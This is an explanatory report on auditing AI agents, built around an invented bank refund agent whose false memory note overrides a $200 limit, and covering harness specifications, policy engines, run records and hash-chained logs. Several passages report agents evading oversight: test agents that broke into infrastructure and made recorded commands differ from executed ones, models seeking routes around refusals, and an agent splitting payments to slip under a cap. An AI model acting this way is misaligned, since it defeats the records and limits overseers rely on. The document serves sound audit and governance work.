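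A nightly snapshot will not contain a note that the agent writes at ten in the morning and deletes at four. Saving the state at every write would capture that note, but it would not show when a true note had become false because the bank changed its policy, unless the bank saved the policy too. Snapshots also copy customers' personal data. Nannini and colleagues report that Spain's data protection authority wants strict retention periods for agent memory and the ability to erase it, so a bank may not be able to keep every snapshot for as long as an auditor would like.

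The evidence that such drift is common is also thinner than Nannini and colleagues suggest, since they cite Rath's simulation as an empirical study.

### Ferrario's criteria and two copies of the agent

The AI Act has no explicit rule for deciding whether two copies are the same system. Ferrario proposes criteria that work both over time and between copies, adapted from a philosophical theory of manufactured objects by Massimiliano Carrara and Pieter Vermaas. They use three properties:

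- The *function* is what the system is designed to do.
- The *trustworthiness profile* is the set of commitments that define correct functioning in its setting, such as accuracy or fairness, and how to measure each one.
- The *trustworthiness level* is an overall grade based on those measurements.

Ferrario and Hatherley write the level at time *t* as

*T*(*t*) = *L*(*m*(*t*))

where *m*(*t*) is the list of measurements and *L* converts them into one of a few grades. A system remains the same from one time to another if its function, profile and level are the same at both. Two copies are the same system at time *t* if they match on all three properties at that time. In the hospital example, the new fairness constraints and explanations change the profile, so the clinicians are right unless the company planned for those changes.

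Now suppose the bank runs two copies of the dispute agent with the same model and harness. Copy B's memory contains the false note, and copy A's does not. Both have the same function. The bank's profile contains one commitment, to handle disputes without serious errors, and it awards level 3 for at least 99.5% correct, level 2 for at least 98%, and level 1 for anything lower. Copy A gets 99.9% right. Copy B does equally well on most disputes but wrongly pays 90% of claims between $200 and $500. (These numbers are invented.)

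| Share of test disputes between $200 and $500 | Copy A | Copy B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.9%, level 3 | 95.4%, level 1 | Different systems |
| 0.3% | 99.9%, level 3 | 99.6%, level 3 | Same system |

Each copy behaves the same way in both rows, and only the mix of test cases differs. Under the second mix, the bank could rely on copy A's results for copy B, even though copy B ignores the refund limit nine times out of ten. If the bank tested both copies with empty memories, it would find no difference between them under either mix.

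The bank can fix this by making compliance with the refund limit a separate commitment, measured with each copy's own memory, and lowering the level if a copy fails to comply. The copies would then count as different systems under both mixes. But Ferrario warns against reacting to every small deviation, and prefers a combined grade in which strength in one area can offset a temporary decline in another. That may be reasonable for speed and accuracy, but a bank should not let quick replies make up for improper payments. Ferrario accepts that the weights depend on the setting and the designer, and asks providers to declare and justify them. An auditor would need to examine those choices first, because a provider could define its levels so broadly that its system never counted as changed.

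Under Ferrario's audit checklist, evidence about one system does not carry over to another if any of the three properties differs. This seems too strict for the two copies, because copy A's results on $50 claims are still evidence about copy B if the note doesn't affect such claims. An auditor can avoid the problem by applying the criteria to a narrower profile that contains only the commitments relevant to the question.

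Oddly, the criteria also allow a system to stop existing and then return. If copy B is a different system in February but loses its note in March and returns to level 3, it becomes the January system again. This is the right result for an auditor, because January's test results did not apply in February but do apply in March, though philosophers may object to it.

### Changes that leave the level intact

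A system can stay at the same level after a change and still mislead the people who rely on it. Ferrario and Hatherley use the term *update opacity* for when users can't tell why the current version gives a different output from the previous one for the same input. In their example, a provider retrains a system that advises doctors on stroke patients. Overall performance improves slightly, and the system stays at its highest level. But it now recommends transferring some elderly patients to a specialist centre more often, and its recommendations for borderline cases change.

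Four days later, a doctor who doesn't know about the update keeps a patient who needs a transfer, and the patient deteriorates. The provider can show that the system stayed within its assessed limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff at launch, but neither can show that the doctor knew what had changed.

Ferrario and Hatherley divide changes into non-tolerable ones, which fall outside what the assessment allowed and require reassessment or another response such as a rollback, and tolerable ones, which don't. For tolerable changes they add a disclosure rule. The provider calculates the distance between the measurements at launch and those after an update, and tells users if it exceeds a threshold:

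Δ(*m*(*t*₀), *m*(*tᵢ*)) > *ε*

One simple distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the measurements. Suppose the bank measures overall accuracy and the share of claims above $200 that the agent passes to staff. With the false note, accuracy falls from 99.9% to 99.6% and the share falls from 99% to 10%. The distance is 0.003 + 0.89, or about 0.89, well above a threshold of, say, 0.05. If the bank had measured accuracy alone, the distance would have been 0.003 and nobody would have received a warning.

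The rule compares each version with the one at launch, so many small changes in the same direction will eventually exceed the threshold. But Ferrario and Hatherley apply it when a provider releases an update, and the agent's notes aren't added through provider updates. The bank would have to recalculate the distance at regular intervals, for example with each snapshot. The proposal is also untested, and its thresholds would have to come from experience in each field.

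### Three test cases

The rules give different results for a new note, a new tool and an instruction that the agent writes for itself. In the table, the note is the false one about the $500 limit, the tool can block a customer's card, and the instruction is "refund duplicate charges without checking the merchant's record".

| Rule | New note | New tool | Self-written instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
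| AI Act | Substantial if unforeseen and compliance suffers | Substantial if unforeseen and it affects compliance or purpose | Substantial if unforeseen and compliance suffers |
| Nannini and colleagues | Emergent drift | Anticipated if on the assessed list | Emergent drift |
| Ferrario | New system if the level changes | New system if the function, profile or level changes | New system if the level changes |
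| Ferrario and Hatherley's disclosure rule | Warn users if the distance is large | Warn users if the distance is large | Warn users if the distance is large |
| Change control plan | Outside the plan if it prohibits notes about limits | Inside the plan if it names the tool | Inside the plan if it sets a check that the instruction passes |
| Snapshots | Visible if present when the bank saves the state | Visible in the tool list | Visible if the bank saves the agent's instructions |

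Persistence is a sensible way to distinguish a change to the system from an ordinary input. If every input counted as a change, each customer's letter would trigger the legal test. The letter disappears when the run ends, but the note affects other customers' cases, so it should count as a change even though a provider might object that it is only an input. Nannini and colleagues make a similar distinction by including memory in the runtime state. Even so, an agent that writes a note in one dispute out of ten will write 10,000 a year, and no bank can reassess the agent after each one. Automatic checks on each note and regular tests of the whole memory are more realistic.

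The added tool is the easiest change to identify, but it may require the most new testing. Nannini and colleagues point out that *k* tools used over *n* steps allow up to *kⁿ* different sequences. Over ten steps, the dispute agent's two original tools allow 1,024 sequences, and a third raises the number to 59,049. If the bank adds the tool to a high-risk agent it bought, and the change is substantial, the bank becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The Act also requires written agreements between providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers, but nobody can have signed one with the supplier of a tool that the agent finds for itself during a run.

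The self-written instruction is the easiest to overlook. It has the same effect as a revised prompt, which Schnurr lists among the changes that may affect compliance, but it may be stored among thousands of ordinary notes in the agent's memory. It could improve the agent's average results while making the agent easier to defraud, since most claims about duplicate charges may be genuine. The Act makes whoever carries out a substantial modification the new provider, a rule that is hard to apply when the agent wrote the change. The bank could avoid much of this difficulty by having the harness hold such instructions as drafts until a staff member tests and approves them. Each would then be an ordinary prompt change with a date and a person responsible.

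## Documents that describe the whole agent or set its limits

A change in an agent is easier to detect if someone recorded what the agent consisted of at the start. A model card covers the model and the developer's test set-up, so some researchers have proposed documents that describe the model and its harness together. Others have proposed written rules that software can check before an agent acts. The bank could have learned from a good description that its dispute agent had no payment cap, and could have set one with a good rule.

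### A specification for the harness

Gertler and colleagues divide the harness into eight components. They list a component separately only if it recurs across systems, can fail independently of the others, and could plausibly affect capability, safety, auditability or cost. Their specification adds fields for the release, the model and the parts that may change later.

| Field | What it records | Dispute agent's entry (invented) |
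|---|---|---|
| Name and release | Exact version and date | Dispute agent 1.0, launch version |
| Model pairing | The model version in each role | One language model, by exact version |
| Orchestration and planning | How the agent divides up a task and when it stops | Looks up the transaction, then refunds the customer or passes the case to staff |
| Context and memory | How the harness assembles the context, what it stores and for how long | Letter, transaction record and similar notes; the agent writes notes freely and they never expire |
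| Tools | The exact list, with versioned definitions | Transaction search and payment function |
| Operational knowledge | Standing instructions and their sources | The prompt gives a refund limit of $200 |
| Sandboxing | Which files, networks and systems the agent can reach | The two tools and the note store |
| Permissions | Which actions run automatically, need approval or are prohibited | Searches and payments of any size run automatically |
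| Verification and observability | Checks on the agent's work, and the traces it leaves | No check before payment; a log of tool requests |
| Runtime limits | Retries, timeouts and checkpoints | At most 20 steps and five minutes |
| Changeable parts | What may change after release, and on whose authority | The agent may change notes; only the bank may change the prompt and tools |

The $200 limit appears under operational knowledge but not under permissions. A reviewer who read this table before launch could have seen that the limit was only an instruction and that nobody checked the notes that might contradict it. Gertler and colleagues keep such entries apart because a single entry for "security" would hide the difference between an agent that escapes its sandbox and one that stays inside it but does something it has no permission to do.

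The note did not exist at launch, so the description doesn't contain it. Gertler and colleagues therefore add three fields for each run: the configuration at the start, a list of material changes, and the state at the end. A change is material if it alters the model, a component's configuration, or the ability to keep and reverse changes.

The false note is a borderline case. It adds an entry to the memory store without changing the memory's configuration, so the bank might not list it. But it also works as a standing instruction, and a new standing instruction changes the agent's operational knowledge. A bank that treated the note as just another entry could fill in every field for the run without recording it.

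Such a description soon goes out of date when people maintain it by hand, so Gertler and colleagues recommend generating it from the harness's configuration where possible. But an agent that can edit its configuration can then also affect the description. For example, it may be able to switch off an approval step and leave that change out of the record. Even the dispute agent, which can edit only its notes, could corrupt a description if the bank's software filled in the refund limit by asking the agent, since it might well answer $500.

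The proposed remedy is to keep an append-only log outside the agent's reach and regularly compare it with independent observations of the system. The comparisons matter because a protected log can still contain false entries. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into parts of the company's own research infrastructure and outside systems. According to Gertler and colleagues, independent investigators found that the agents had shared ways of making the recorded commands differ from the ones they ran. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained some spoofing, all of it on a small scale.

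Nobody has yet tested whether the specification helps an auditor. Gertler and colleagues filled in a sample entry for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from its public documentation. They found that Claude Code produces none of the three run-level records by itself, although its logs can be used to partly reconstruct changes.

The evidence behind the proposal also comes from coding agents. Claude Opus 4.5 solved one of 50 mobile-app tasks (2%) in one harness and six (12%) in another. Gertler and colleagues call this a sixfold difference, but with so few tasks solved, much of it could be due to chance. A set of 169 coding tasks provides better evidence. On those tasks, one package of harness changes raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72. Gertler and colleagues accept that the usefulness of their eight components outside coding is still a hypothesis.

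### What developers disclose about their agents

Developers publish much less than these fields would require. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 pieces of public information about each of 30 prominent general-purpose agents, as of December 31, 2025. Eight of the 45 concerned safety, which made 240 safety entries across the 30 agents, and 135 of them were empty.

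| What the developer documents | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Detailed traces of actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Scores on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Sandboxing or similar isolation | 9 |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |

The four agents with their own system cards were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. For 25 of the 30 agents, the developer disclosed no internal safety results, and for 23 there was no information about outside testing. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page, 13 of the agents operate at frontier levels of autonomy, and the developers of nine of those disclose no safety evaluation of the agent itself.

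A bank would probably build its dispute agent on a business platform, the category with the most gaps in the index. Of the safety entries for the 13 business platforms, 66% were empty, compared with 44% for chat assistants. Seven of the 13 described safeguards that customers could set up but didn't describe any sandboxing. Staufer and colleagues point out that a platform's developer can't anticipate every way customers will use it, and customers can't inspect the underlying model. A bank could therefore describe its own prompt and permissions accurately and still have to leave parts of the specification blank.

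An empty entry means the researchers found nothing public, but the developer may have run tests without publishing them. The companies had four weeks to correct their entries, and only four of them offered substantive comments. The index is almost a year old, and it left out agents built for a single field, such as legal analysis. It gives a fair picture of what a customer could learn before buying an agent, but it contains no evidence about any particular run.

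### Agents in recent system cards

The large laboratories disclose more, and some of their tests resemble the dispute agent's work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which the company's models did office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Each task could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a *confirmation policy*, which is a set of instructions on when the model must stop and ask the user.

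The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 38.0% without the policy and 7.4% with it. For GPT-6 Astra, the rates were 6.8% and 4.3%. A page of instructions can therefore make the same weights look dangerous or fairly safe, though it made much less difference to the newer model. OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke mistakes, so mistakes should be rarer in ordinary use.

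The harness may matter even more in other tests. Gertler and colleagues cite a preliminary result in which OpenAI's models attacked systems outside their task over 100 times less often in a production harness, with its prompt, than in the research set-up. They caution that the result is specific to one evaluation. But a safety figure that could change a hundredfold with the harness is of little use to a customer who doesn't know which harness produced it.

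On September 29, 2026, OpenAI added an appendix to the Astra card about *dots*, which are agents that run continuously, each with its own cloud computer. OpenAI compared the model in the dots harness with the same model in Codex and found similarly low rates of severe misbehaviour (0.84% in dots). The two harnesses had different confirmation policies and gave them different priority, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the harness. Three other tests come closer to the refund:

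- *Changed permissions.* OpenAI altered the environment in the middle of a task, for example by withdrawing a permission. The agent responded properly in 45 of 49 episodes, including all 17 in which the change of permission was explicit.
- *Chains of tasks.* The agent did a first task, five or ten related ones and a final one, and what it was allowed to do often changed without anyone telling it. Moderate violations, such as carrying information between unrelated tasks, rose from 8.6% of samples to 19.7% when the number of tasks in between doubled. There were no severe ones.
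- *Misleading hints.* OpenAI planted notifications that encouraged unsupported conclusions or improper actions. The agent misbehaved in none of 151 tasks.

Some of the rise in the second test comes from having more tasks in which to go wrong. If each task carried the same risk, going from seven tasks to twelve would raise 8.6% to about 14%. The rest of the rise may be due to chance, or accumulated context may make each later task riskier.

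The test with misleading hints is the closest to a false note. Its result is encouraging but compatible with a failure rate of up to about 2%, by the same calculation as for the bank's 2,000 disputes. The test used OpenAI's harness, which has its own confirmation policy, so the bank would have to repeat the test with the bank's own notes and payment function. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated November 17, covers a newer version of the model, so these figures may be out of date for that version.

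Anthropic groups its agent safety tests for Mythos 5.1 under malicious use of coding and computer-use agents, influence operations, and prompt injection. In June, Anthropic had reported that Mythos 5 had the best result up to then on an outside benchmark for prompt injection. All of these tests involve a malicious user or an attacker. The dispute agent could have written its false note after an honest customer misremembered the limit, and the bank could learn little about that kind of error from good results against attackers.

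### Rules that software can check

Even a complete description of an agent can't stop it from making a payment. *Policy Cards* proposes a file of rules that accompanies a deployed agent. Each rule specifies who is acting, the action, what it applies to, a condition, and an effect, which is to allow the action, deny it, or refer it to a person.

The card also lists *obligations*, actions that are always required in certain circumstances, such as recording a customer's consent. It names the evidence the system must store for each decision. An exception to a rule needs a justification, a named approver and an expiry date.

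One of the worked examples is an agent that makes bank payments. The card allows a payment of up to £2,000 if the customer has passed identity checks, the risk score is below 0.70, the device is trusted, there is no match on a sanctions list, and the customer has paid this recipient before. A high risk score sends the payment to a member of staff. A failed identity check or a suspected money-laundering account blocks it. The system logs the rule it applied, along with details such as the amount and the identity status. It keeps the log for 90 days, and staff review it every 14 days.

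Before a card is used, a program called a validator checks that no section is missing, that the dates make sense, that every rule has one of the three permitted effects, and that the system logs the evidence each rule needs. These checks don't establish that the rules cover every case or agree with one another, and the three printed examples do neither. A low-risk payment of £3,000 to a familiar recipient fits none of them, while a small payment to a suspected money-laundering account can fit both the rule that allows it and the rule that denies it. A bank would have to add a default for cases that no rule covers and decide which rule applies when two conflict.

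The example also sets a target that at most 1% of payment attempts breach the policy. A bank that made 100,000 payment attempts a year could breach the policy 1,000 times and still meet that target, so an auditor shouldn't treat a met target as evidence that a given payment was proper.

The card's effect depends on what applies it. Software between the agent and its tools can do this, but *Policy Cards* also envisions agents that read their own cards and check themselves. The dispute agent would then have both the $200 rule and the $500 note in its context, and might follow either.

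The proposal's validation consists of cards for banking, medical triage and military planning, all of which pass the validator. This shows that the format can express rules from quite different fields, but not that an agent with such a card breaks fewer rules.

### Rules that look at earlier steps

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that many violations are properties of a sequence. A company may reasonably let an agent read its customer database and also let it send email. An email to an outsider after the agent has read the database may be a leak, although each step is permitted. Ordinary permissions can't detect this because they ignore what came before. Kaptein and colleagues therefore define a policy as a function that takes the agent's history into account:

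*π*(*A*, *P*, *s*, Σ)

- *A* is the agent's identity, with its registered purpose and owner.
- *P* is the partial path, meaning the steps completed so far with their inputs and outputs.
- *s* is the action that the agent proposes to take next.
- Σ (sigma) is information shared across all the organisation's agents, such as which of them has seen confidential data.

The result is the probability, from 0 to 1, that the proposed action would break the policy. An ordinary permission is a special case that uses only *A* and the type of action. An instruction in a prompt isn't a policy in this sense, because it makes a violation less likely but doesn't check for one.

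A *policy engine* intercepts each proposed action, applies every policy, and combines the results into one score:

*v* = 1 − (1 − *π*₁)(1 − *π*₂)…(1 − *πₙ*)

Suppose an agent has completed ten steps and proposes to email a merchant. One policy rises steadily with the length of the run and reaches 1 at fifty steps, so it gives 0.2. A second policy, which concerns leaks, gives 0 if the agent has read nothing sensitive, and otherwise gives the highest sensitivity level the agent has read divided by the maximum level. If the agent has read a customer's account history, at level 3 out of 4, this policy gives 0.75. The combined score is 1 − (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.75), or 0.8. Without the account history, the same email would score 0.2. The engine then lets the action through, pauses it (perhaps to ask a person), or blocks it, depending on thresholds the organisation chooses.

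The formula is exact only if the policies' risks are independent. Ten policies that each give 0.1 produce a score of 0.65, even if all ten scores are based on the same feature of the action. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that many low scores together could block an action that no single policy would block.

They also summarise a whole run by the score at its last step, which can miss an earlier leak. If the agent emails the account history and then closes the case, the closing step scores 0 under the leak policy, and the final score may be low. An auditor should look at the highest score in a run instead.

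The larger problem is that nobody has calibrated the scores. In the implementation that Kaptein and colleagues describe, a score indicates how serious a concern is, so 0.7 does not mean that 70% of such actions are violations. They present no experiments. Two of the three also work at Kyvvu, the company that develops this implementation, so they have a stake in the approach.

### A rule for the dispute agent

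Even with a $200 cap on each payment, the dispute agent could still refund the whole $450 by making three payments of $150.

| Step | Proposed action | Cap of $200 on each payment | Cap of $200 on the total for a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up the transaction | Allowed | Allowed |
| 2 | Refund $150 | Allowed | Allowed; total $150 |
| 3 | Refund $150 | Allowed | Referred to staff; total would be $300 |
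| 4 | Refund $150 | Allowed | Not reached |

This is a realistic worry. In another test, OpenAI checked whether models that met a barrier, such as a refusal of access, looked for a way around it. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 64% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 19%, mostly where little was at stake. An agent whose notes give a limit of $500 might treat a refused payment of $450 as a technical fault and try smaller amounts.

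The bank could write the second cap in the format of a Policy Card:

| Part of the rule | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who | Dispute agent |
| Action | Make a refund |
| Applies to | A disputed card payment |
| Condition | This refund plus earlier refunds on the same dispute exceeds the limit in the bank's approved policy |
| Effect | Refer to staff |
| Evidence to store | Dispute number, amount, running total, version of the approved policy, name of the employee who decided |

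For this to work, the harness must calculate the running total and supply it to the software that applies the rule. The total must also persist between runs. If the agent made the three payments in three separate runs, each path would contain only one of them, so the bank would have to keep the total in the shared information Σ.

With this rule in force, the $450 request would have gone to a member of staff. Like any cap, though, the rule would allow an undeserved refund of $150. The rule could also fail if the agent found another way to reach the payment system. Kaptein and colleagues stress that an agent able to write and run code may get around the engine, and that their guarantees hold only if it can't. If an outside company runs the agent and gives the bank only its logs, the bank can check payments against the rule only after they are made.

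The engine's decisions are easier to audit than the agent's. Kaptein and colleagues require every policy to give the same result for the same inputs, so an auditor who has the stored path, the proposed action and the shared information can recalculate the score and confirm why the engine referred the payment to staff. The auditor can't use the same method to establish why the agent proposed $450. A path includes reads from memory, so it should contain the false note, but it should also contain the customer's letter, the transaction record and everything else the agent had read by then, any of which could have led to the request.

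## Records of individual runs

To explain the $450 payment, the auditor needs a *run record*, the stored evidence of that one run: what the agent read and did, what results it got, who approved anything, and how the bank had configured the system. The best-known precedent is the aircraft flight recorder, which continuously stores cockpit sound and measurements such as altitude and airspeed so that investigators can reconstruct the last minutes before a crash. In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots, which would similarly store sensor readings and the robot's internal state. An agent's run record also has to include text, often a lot of it and some of it private.

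### How a run record is built

The harness does most of the recording, because everything the model reads and writes passes through it. At each step it can store the context it sent, the model's reply, and settings such as the model version and temperature. The tools can store the requests they received, their results and any errors. If a staff member approves an action, the approval system can store their name and decision. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends keeping the inputs and outputs of every component, and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent uses it.

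They also match parts of the record to the causes an investigator might find. The stored prompt can reveal a fault in the system, such as a badly written standing instruction, but a fault in the agent's surroundings, such as a misleading web page, shows up only if someone stored the outside text. The model's replies and any visible reasoning can help with both. A bank that stored its prompts and payments but not its agent's notes could therefore check its instructions and still miss the cause of the refund.

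Log entries need to show how they are connected, because a busy bank's systems write entries from many disputes at once. Each entry usually carries its own ID, the ID of its run, and the ID of the entry that led to it. An auditor can then trace a payment back to the model call that requested it.

### Whether the text is in the record

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises monitoring data from software, defines a common format for recording agent runs in its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. Each operation, such as a model call, produces a *span*, and linked spans form a *trace*.

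OpenTelemetry's conventions require the name of the operation and the model's provider. They call for the agent's name and version if available, and recommend the temperature, the number of input and output tokens, and the reason the model stopped. But the messages, standing instructions and tool definitions are all "Opt-In", so software that follows the conventions doesn't record them unless someone turns them on. OpenTelemetry warns that messages are likely to contain personal data.

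A default trace of the disputed run would therefore record the time and token counts of each model call, but the false note would appear only as a few extra input tokens.

Other tools have different defaults. AI SDK, a kit for building AI applications, records inputs and outputs once a developer has set up monitoring. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails library doesn't capture content by default. A bank that has a trace may therefore not have the text of the inputs and outputs.

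For production systems that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommend storing the text separately, under its own access controls, and putting a reference to it on the trace. This would suit a bank, although the conventions didn't yet define a common format for the references. They also let software truncate long messages, so a note could be missing from the record even when content capture is on.

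According to OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions*, the project has moved its work on these conventions to a separate repository. TrueFoundry, which sells AI infrastructure, reports that the newer conventions are still in development and that content capture is still optional.

### The dispute agent's run record

Here is a short record of the run that paid the $450. The numbers and dates are invented.

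| Entry | Recorded by | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harness | Run 5526 starts on April 14; model version; launch prompt, with the $200 limit; two tools |
| 2 | Harness | The customer's letter about a $450 charge |
| 3 | Memory store | Note 118: "refund limit raised to $500"; author: run 3071; date: February 9 |
| 4 | Harness | The model requests the transaction record |
| 5 | Transaction search | The record of a $450 charge |
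| 6 | Harness | The model requests a refund of $450 |
| 7 | Payment function | $450 paid; no approval requested |
| 8 | Harness | The agent tells the customer about the refund; the run ends |

Entries 6 and 7 are enough to show that the agent broke the bank's policy. The auditor can find out where the $500 came from only if the memory store wrote enough detail into entry 3.

| What entry 3 contains | What the auditor can learn |
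|---|---|
| "One note returned" | The agent had a note of some kind |
| The note's number | The text, if the note is still in memory and nobody has changed it |
| The text | The context contained a $500 limit that contradicted the prompt |
| The text and the author run | In run 3071, a customer's letter claimed that the limit was $500, and the agent saved the claim as a fact |
| The text, the author run and the date | The limit was $200 on February 9, so the note was false from the start; any later run may have read it |

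The auditor needs all three details because the right repair depends on them. If the limit had been $500 on February 9, the note would have been true when the agent wrote it, and the repair would be to make notes expire. But the note was false from the start, so the bank should check notes before the agent saves them. The auditor needs the date even though the record of run 3071 also has one, because the bank may have deleted that record by April.

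### A verdict in five parts

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, work out what a record must contain before an audit can end in a defensible verdict. For them, auditability is what makes *accountability* possible, meaning that an auditor can determine whether the system complied and who was responsible. They write the verdict as

*V* = (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*)

Each of the five parts depends on a separate dimension of auditability, and each dimension has two measures.

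| Part of the verdict | Dimension | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| *s*: the action | Action recoverability | Share of relevant actions in the record; share of the necessary fields present for each recorded action |
| *c*: its context | Lifecycle coverage | Share of the run's phases in the record; total size of the missing phases |
| *ν*: complied or violated | Policy checkability | Share of rules that the auditor can decide from the record; delay before a violation becomes detectable |
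| *r*: who was responsible | Responsibility attribution | Share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility; average length of chain recovered |
| *σ*: protection of the record | Evidence integrity | Level of protection, from 0 to 3; time needed to verify it |

For the refund, *s* is the $450 payment and *c* is a run with no retries and no approval, in which the agent had read note 118. The verdict *ν* is "violated". The other two parts take more work.

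A phase is a part of a run, such as a retry, an approval or a handover to another agent. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocks an agent's email. The agent changes the text and tries again, and a person approves the second version. If the record contains only the email that went out, an auditor can't tell whether the agent was evading a rule. Similarly, a $150 refund looks harmless unless the record also includes a $450 request refused a moment earlier.

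A chain of responsibility traces an action back from whatever carried it out to whoever started it. For the refund, the chain would go from the payment function to the agent to the customer. It would leave out run 3071, which wrote the note but never delegated anything to run 5526. The refund therefore needs the more general form that Nian and colleagues use for outcomes with several contributors, which replaces the chain with a graph of which component's output influenced which action.

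A run counts as auditable, for a given set of rules, if it meets a threshold on each of seven measures. The other three (delay, chain length and verification time) describe how good or how costly the audit is. Nian and colleagues offer no guidance on where to set the thresholds, and averages can mislead. Suppose the bank decides that a memory lookup needs four fields: the note's number, text, author run and date. If the record has only the number but has complete entries for the search and the payment, the average share of fields present is

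(1/4 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.75

With a threshold of 0.7, the run would pass this test even though the auditor couldn't read the note. A bank would do better to name the fields that must never be missing.

### How one missing field can make a rule undecidable

An auditor who checks a rule against a record can reach one of three results: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or the record is insufficient to decide. Nian and colleagues write the third result as ⊥. They prove that if a rule requires a field that is absent from every relevant entry, the result is always ⊥, however many events of the same kind the record contains.

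A bank might require a member of staff to approve any refund above $200. To check compliance, the auditor needs the refund amount and the approver's name. If the payment function never stores the name, the auditor can't tell an approved refund of $450 from an unapproved one, even with 100,000 entries. If three of the bank's ten rules need that name, the share of rules the auditor can check falls from 100% to 70%.

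Nian and colleagues admit that this is not a deep result, and it follows almost directly from how they define "required". It is also slightly too strict, because a $150 refund complies with the rule whoever approved it, so the missing name matters only for larger refunds. The practical lesson is still sound. The bank should work backward from its rules to its list of fields before launch, because nobody can add a field to old entries. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) similarly distinguishes having a record from having a sufficient one.

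The framework covers only rules that a machine can check. It doesn't cover a rule such as "Don't reveal anything that could identify a customer", because deciding whether a sentence identifies someone takes judgement.

### Hash chains and levels of integrity

An auditor also has to know that nobody changed the record afterwards. The usual protection is a *hash chain*. A hash is a kind of checksum. With a good hash function, such as SHA-256, finding another text with the same code is infeasible. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, published a small program that builds a chain as follows:

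1. The program writes an entry with its time, type and details.
2. It attaches the hash of the previous entry. The first entry has no predecessor, so it gets the fixed word "GENESIS".
3. It computes a hash of the two together and stores it with the entry.
4. It repeats this for each new entry, so every hash depends on all the entries before it.
5. To verify the record, an auditor recomputes the hashes from the beginning. The program reports the position of the first one that doesn't match.

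In symbols, where *eₙ* is the *n*th entry and *hₙ* its hash:

*hₙ* = SHA-256(*eₙ*, *hₙ₋₁*)

Suppose someone at the bank changes "$500" to "$200" in entry 3 of the refund record. Entry 3 will no longer match its hash. If the person also replaces that hash, the check on entry 4 will fail, because entry 4's hash depends on entry 3's old hash.

However, someone who can rewrite the whole file can recompute every hash from entry 3 to entry 8 in less than a second, and the chain will still verify. Deleting entries 7 and 8 also leaves a valid, shorter chain. Ojewale and colleagues write that verification can confirm nobody has altered or truncated the record, but this is true only if the auditor has a copy of the latest hash from somewhere that person couldn't reach. They suggest lodging hashes with an outside timestamping service, which would solve the problem.

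Nian and colleagues rank protection in four levels:

- *Level 0, none.* Anyone with access can change entries without detection.
- *Level 1, append-only.* The storage system prevents people from deleting or reordering entries, but no hashes connect them.
- *Level 2, hash-chained.* A changed entry breaks the links after it.
- *Level 3, signed.* The system also signs entries with a secret key, and outsiders can check the signatures without relying on the system that produced them.

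The order has exceptions. An append-only store run by another company may be safer than a hash chain in a file that the agent can edit. A signature can reveal only changes made after signing. If the bank signs its April records in June, the signature won't help the auditor detect changes made in May. None of the levels can establish that an entry was true when the system wrote it.

### Evidence that such records are feasible

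Nian and colleagues describe three ways to get evidence for an audit. Developers can look for gaps before launch, software can control and record actions during the run, and investigators can reconstruct missing information afterwards. The team tested one tool for each approach.

For the first, their scanner Agent Audit examined the code of six well-known open-source agent projects and produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted unchecked input from the model. Nian and colleagues argue that systems with such faults are unlikely to produce trustworthy records, which is plausible, but the scan didn't examine any records. Many of the findings may also be false alarms, since the scanner put only 134 in its highest confidence tier. When a later version scanned OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, it produced 680 findings and automatically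 classified 615 of them as likely false alarms. Most of those reflected OpenClaw's deliberate trust in its extensions, so the proportion may be lower elsewhere. One finding resembles the refund: a *skill*, or reusable set of instructions, included an instruction to edit a memory file that influences the agent's later sessions.

The second tool, Aegis, gives stronger evidence. Like the policy engine that Kaptein and colleagues describe, it can block a tool call or refer it to a person before the tool runs. It also writes a signed, hash-chained entry for the call. Across 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so the added delay is not a good reason to go without such records.

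Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a set the researchers put together, and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. With only 48 attacks tested, it might still miss up to about 6% of similar ones. At the same false alarm rate, a bank that handles 100,000 disputes a year, with two tool calls in each, would have about 2,400 false alarms a year.

A record like this would probably still have omitted the false note, because Aegis records tool calls and the dispute agent's harness looks up notes itself before the model makes any call. The bank would have had signed evidence of the payment but no record of the reason for it. To capture the note, the bank would also have to record what the harness puts into the context.

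The third tool is for cases where the logs are gone and only a team's final text remains. The tool uses a secret key to slightly bias each agent's choice of words as it writes. Someone with the key can later estimate which agent wrote which passage. In teams of four to six agents, the tool attributed 82% to 87% of the tokens correctly.

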